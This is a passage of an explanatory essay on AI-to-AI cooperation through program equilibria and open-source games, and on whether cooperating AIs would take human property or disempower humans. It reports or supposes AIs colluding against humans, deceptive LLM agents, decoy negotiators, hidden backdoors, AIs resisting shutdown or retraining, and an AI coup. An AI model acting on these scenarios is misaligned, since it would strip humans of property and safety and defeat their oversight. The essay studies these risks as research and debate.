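The researchers then gave each program only a set of probabilities about which opponent it faced. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When programs required a probability of 80%, and signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% needed much less information, and those that required certainty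 needed full transparency.

Superintelligences may behave nothing like these eight programs. Some of the results also assume an answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Under the opposite answer, about 96% of populations still reached full cooperation with full transparency, but partial transparency no longer had a single threshold. Even so, the experiment suggests that AIs could cooperate without seeing each other completely, and that people might prevent some collusion by limiting what AIs can learn about each other.

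### Language models in open-source games

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can play games of this kind. The researchers first showed models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Current models are much stronger, so these figures probably understate what AIs can do now.

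Next, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each run had two agents and ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a new program and could read the one their opponent had used in the previous stage. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then simulated competition among the three types. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both honest and deceptive populations were stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

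This is only weak evidence that AIs could make the agreements Yudkowsky has in mind. In a repeated game, a program can sustain cooperation by copying its opponent's last move, without reading any code, and the agents' programs made much less use of the opponent's code after the first stage. The agents were also reading short programs written for the game, which is far easier than reading another AI's mind.

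Outside these games, Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of AI agents cooperating with each other in incidents in 2026.

### Could people send a program?

Yudkowsky also claims that people could not join such agreements, because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. One objection is that they might not have to, because each party could send a simple, readable program to negotiate for it, and a closed system could run these programs and reveal only the result. The parties could remain as hard to read as people are now. Researchers have long applied the same theory to human institutions. Critch and colleagues sketch a signed statement that would let two organisations cooperate by an argument like Löb's, once they had inspected each other's rules and culture.

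People could also rely on proofs that are too long for them to read, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Duclaux and colleagues relied on 159,000 lines of Lean, most of them written by AI agents. The computer checked every step, and the results depend on ten definitions that a person can inspect. An AI that wanted a deal with people could send a proof with its proposal.

But a proof helps only if it proves the right statement. Cooperation is easy to define in the prisoner's dilemma, where "cooperate" is one of two possible moves. An agreement to protect people would need exact definitions of harm and ownership, with no loopholes for much more capable minds to find. People could check every step of the proof and still accept a bad deal because they had misunderstood a definition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to miss this kind of cheating. An AI could also send a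 negotiator that knew nothing of its real plans, and later ignore whatever the negotiator had agreed to.

Yudkowsky adds that if people could verify a superintelligence's intentions this well, they would not need an arrangement of many AIs, because they could negotiate with a single one or build one they knew would cooperate. A readable program could make human promises believable, but people would still need to offer something the AIs wanted. Tennenholtz's result guarantees each player only what it could secure against hostile opponents, which might be almost nothing for humans facing superintelligences.

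Yudkowsky has conceded that he could believe people might get relatively weak general AIs, trained as today's are, not to cooperate with each other. He then asked how people would use those AIs to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Another participant in the discussion answered that people could use the weaker AIs to design defences, test them with simulated attacks and build them before the stronger AIs arrived.

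## Whether AIs that can cooperate would exclude humans

If AIs can make and keep agreements with each other, they could agree to divide human property among themselves or to leave it alone. Yudkowsky expects them to divide it because he thinks they would gain from it and lose nothing. Whether he is right depends on what other AIs would conclude from the theft, how closely AIs and humans already live under the same institutions, and what humans can offer in trade.

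### The next victim

Guive Assadi has given the fullest recent defence of Hanson's side. He begins with Alaska, where the property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because taking the property would make everyone else wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they earn also work and invest less, so even those who took the property would find less to buy.

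In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan asked why this should protect people who no longer do any useful work. Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war. And many of the people who lost their property had been producing food and goods, whereas humans who lived off investments in an economy run by AIs would produce nothing.

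Assadi replied that AIs will become obsolete too. Suppose there are several kinds of AI, and the weakest kind still does useful work. One day it will be as useless as humans are, and if AIs have established by then that the useless lose their property, it will lose its savings. The weaker AIs therefore have a reason to oppose robbing humans. The argument requires that AI progress continues and that new AIs replace old ones. Filan thought it might be easier to upgrade an old AI than a person, in which case the AI might never end up in the humans' position.

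Filan then imagined AIs that would never become obsolete and made up 60% of the workforce. Assadi answered that if they robbed humans, the other 40% might strike or demand higher wages. Filan replied that the strong AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple work. They did not settle how hard the computers would be to break. If the strong AIs could replace the weak ones cheaply, they would have little reason to fear a strike.

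### The farmer and the hen

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that other AIs would see robbing humans as a precedent. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that nobody would call a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours without contradiction.

The farmer's neighbours trust him because they know he takes eggs from hens, not from people. But hens have never owned anything under the farmer's law, whereas humans would own shares, land and bonds in the same markets as AIs. An AI with shares in a company would want to know what would happen to them if the human shareholders lost theirs. Assadi expects this concern to deter AIs from confiscating human property even when humans do no work, because mass confiscation could disrupt capital markets generally.

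He also thinks people fail to trade with animals mainly because animals cannot understand an offer. In an example he takes from the researcher Katja Grace, ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and the wage to them. Humans can understand an offer even if they cannot understand everything an AI does. Similarly, a man selling ice cream on a beach may have no idea how Amazon works, yet Amazon does not take his property. This example is weaker than it looks, because the ice cream seller can rely on courts and police that Amazon does not run, while humans might have to rely on other AIs.

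Filan asked why people kill pigs. If the fear of setting a precedent worked across such large differences in ability, people would spare pigs in the hope that future AIs would spare people. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. He added that animals don't follow a rule against killing either, since they kill each other and sometimes kill people. Filan said that most people who work on AI risk think about future AIs all the time and still aren't vegetarians. This is an informal impression, but these are the people most likely to worry about the precedent.

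### How much risk would be worth taking

An illustrative calculation shows how strong the fear of a precedent must be. Suppose that *n* equal AIs own everything except a share *h* of the world's wealth, which belongs to humans. Each AI then has (1 − *h*)/*n*. If the AIs take the human share and divide it equally, each has 1/*n*. But suppose the robbery also adds a probability *p* that an AI will later lose everything, because the others have learned to rob. Each AI can then expect (1 − *p*)/*n* on average. Robbing humans pays when

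(1 − *p*)/*n* > (1 − *h*)/*n*,

which simplifies to

*p* < *h*.

The number of AIs makes no difference. If humans own 10% of the world's wealth, robbing them is worthwhile as long as the added risk, *p*, is below 10%, but if they own 0.1%, *p* must be below 0.1%. Small holdings are therefore much safer than large ones, as Hanson expected, as long as robbing humans still risks setting a precedent. If AIs can inspect each other's minds and confirm that they will rob only humans, *p* falls to zero and even the smallest holding is worth taking.

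Hanson's argument therefore works even if the risk is small, while Yudkowsky's requires almost no risk. Assadi doubts that AIs could remove the risk completely. He cites the difficulty of reading neural networks and points out that when two AIs jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, one of them might hide a back door in it. If he is right, a small human holding could survive even among AIs that trust each other a good deal. A large holding, such as humans will have when AIs overtake them, would be in much more danger.

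The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the value of trade with humans, which would both make robbery less attractive. It also leaves out the AIs' feelings about people, which might lead them to spare humans even if *p* were zero, or to attack at a loss out of hatred. And it assumes the AIs are all equals, though the weakest would have the most to fear from a precedent.

### Colonists and horses

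In his 2022 blog post "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?", Hanson called it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally coordinate to merge into one system and so escape the checks of competition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, replied that rivals can exclude an outsider without merging or even making peace with each other. European powers fought each other constantly and still divided up much of Africa, Asia and the Americas. A Native American who expected to benefit from the laws that kept peace among Europeans would have been disastrously wrong.

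Kokotajlo thought that AIs that coordinate no better than humans would probably still join a coup once it was likely to succeed. If so, humans could lose out even if AIs never learned to read each other's code. He expected some AIs to have human allies at first, but AIs would keep gaining power relative to humans, so those allies would eventually become a burden to their own side.

Hanson accepted that AIs could become powerful, but doubted they would naturally form a coalition against humans. He wrote that horses lost out to humans, but horses had not built humans or put each one to work for a particular horse. AIs will begin with human owners and customers, which gives them ties to people and reasons to compete with each other.

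Kokotajlo answered with a story about an imaginary island called Atlantis. Europeans arrive in 1500 and can land only with the islanders' permission. The Atlanteans hire them as craftsmen and servants, but forbid their own people to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought the Atlanteans should expect to lose their power or their lives long before then, even though the Europeans started out working for them. That ending is his judgement, not evidence. But Hanson's answer depends on the early ties between humans and AIs lasting, and they might weaken as AIs come to deal mostly with each other.

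Assadi reads the history of conquest differently, arguing that conquerors seldom took everything. He notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. He considers Tasmania the clearest case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off about 12,000 years before settlers arrived. The gap in technology was enormous, the two groups had never shared a legal system, and the Tasmanians had no authorities who could negotiate. AIs, by contrast, would begin inside the human legal system, and Assadi expects them to overtake people gradually, with different skills improving at different times.

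The Cherokee are a harder case for him. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a similar system of government, but Andrew Jackson's administration expelled them anyway. Assadi blames racism and a lack of police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that the expulsion was a mistake even in selfish terms, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. But white Americans went on buying and selling land without much fear that they would be next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs could likewise rob humans and still trust each other.

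Filan also concluded from the Cherokee case that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagined that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property. If 100 such AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 39%. Assadi hoped that the other AIs would stop any that tried, to protect the system, as the United States should have stopped the settlers.

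Assadi also thinks that denying AIs rights would divide them more sharply from humans, and he compares the danger to slave revolts, some of which ended in massacres of free people. Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, expects AIs' ability to coordinate to grow gradually and visibly, so people might notice AIs cooperating in small ways before the AIs could stage a coup. Gradual growth would help only if people still had the power to respond and the AIs had not hidden how well they could cooperate.

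Assadi does not think property rights would make humans completely safe. He told Filan that he put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at around 5–10% with property rights, and perhaps twice that without them. His main worry was that a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, might overtake the rest of the world very quickly and no longer need its economy.

### What humans could still sell

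Salib and Goldstein offer an argument that doesn't depend on AIs fearing each other. They treat all AIs as one player and all humans as another. Under present law an AI is property, so its owner can shut it down or retrain it, and an AI with other goals has reason to resist. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs, with the humans' listed first:

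| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack although both would prefer peace.

Salib and Goldstein then give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side gains 3 from every deal. The most either side could have gained by attacking is 5,000, and after 1,667 deals each has more than that.

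Peace is then an equilibrium, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein call this a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other will. How much trust this takes depends on the value of trade. Let *V* be the total each side would gain from trading, and *q* the probability that the other side will trade and not attack. Trading pays when

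*qV* > 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*).

Each side must be about 91% sure that the other is peaceful if *V* is 5,100, but anything above 10% is enough if *V* is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would provide some of this trust by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

Two of the model's assumptions make peace look easier than it may be. First, a deal in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed, but this is true only for very patient players. If a player values each deal 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 prize for attacking. Second, that prize stays the same however rich the other side becomes, although a richer victim would be more tempting to rob.

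AIs must also keep wanting something that humans can provide. Salib and Goldstein think this could last long after AIs become better at every job, because of comparative advantage. They describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would take $500 worth of her time, so she pays an accountant $300 instead, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI might similarly pay people to maintain its servers to free its resources for something more valuable.

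Whether an AI would exclude humans depends on which resource is scarce. In an earlier version of their article, Salib and Goldstein compare an AI that is short of computer chips with one that is short of energy. People don't need chips to live, so an AI could save chips by hiring them. But people need energy, and an AI that could do the same work with less energy than they use would gain by taking over the power supply and letting them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would stop protecting humans once AIs had nothing to gain from trading with them.

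Even then, the damage from a war might protect humans. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peace that gave each of them more than that. Suppose instead that AIs had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%. They could expect about 98% from fighting, so they would still gain from a peace that left humans slightly less than 2%. But if they could win with certainty and without damage, they would have no selfish reason to leave humans anything. Assadi's argument matters most in that case, because the AIs might still fear each other.

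### Losing out under the law

Humans could also lose their property without any conspiracy. A reader asked Salib and Goldstein whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. In reply, they mentioned cost disease, the tendency of work that is hard to speed up to take a growing share of spending. As manufacturing became more productive in the 20th century, its share of the economy shrank. If some work still needed humans, that work might likewise earn a large share of total income. But this would only happen if AIs couldn't provide a good enough substitute.

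Like Hanson, Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most property by lawful means, and he told Filan that he saw no reason for a war in such a world. But people could keep all their savings and still be able to buy less and less of what AIs also want. If human savings grew by 2% a year while AIs bid up the price of land and energy by 5% a year, the amount of land and energy those savings could buy would halve about every 24 years. People who owned land or power stations would gain from the higher prices, but AIs might outbid everyone else for necessities.

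The law could also change in small steps. Before Jackson, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they would need much less land, and then to give up most of the rest. Assadi called this "a semi-coerced sale" and thought it was economically rational, though he did not call it just. His argument is therefore much stronger against taking everything than against taking a large part.

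Salib and Goldstein worry that human governments might tax AIs so heavily that their property rights would mean little. If AIs gained control of the government, they could do the same to humans. A land tax that only AIs could afford would force people to sell, even if it applied equally to everyone. Such a tax might cause very little of the fear that would deter open robbery, because governments often raise taxes without making owners fear for all their property. Salib and Goldstein note that few governments ruin foreign companies and immigrants with taxes, even though these groups often can't vote, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans would not have that protection if they had nothing left to sell.
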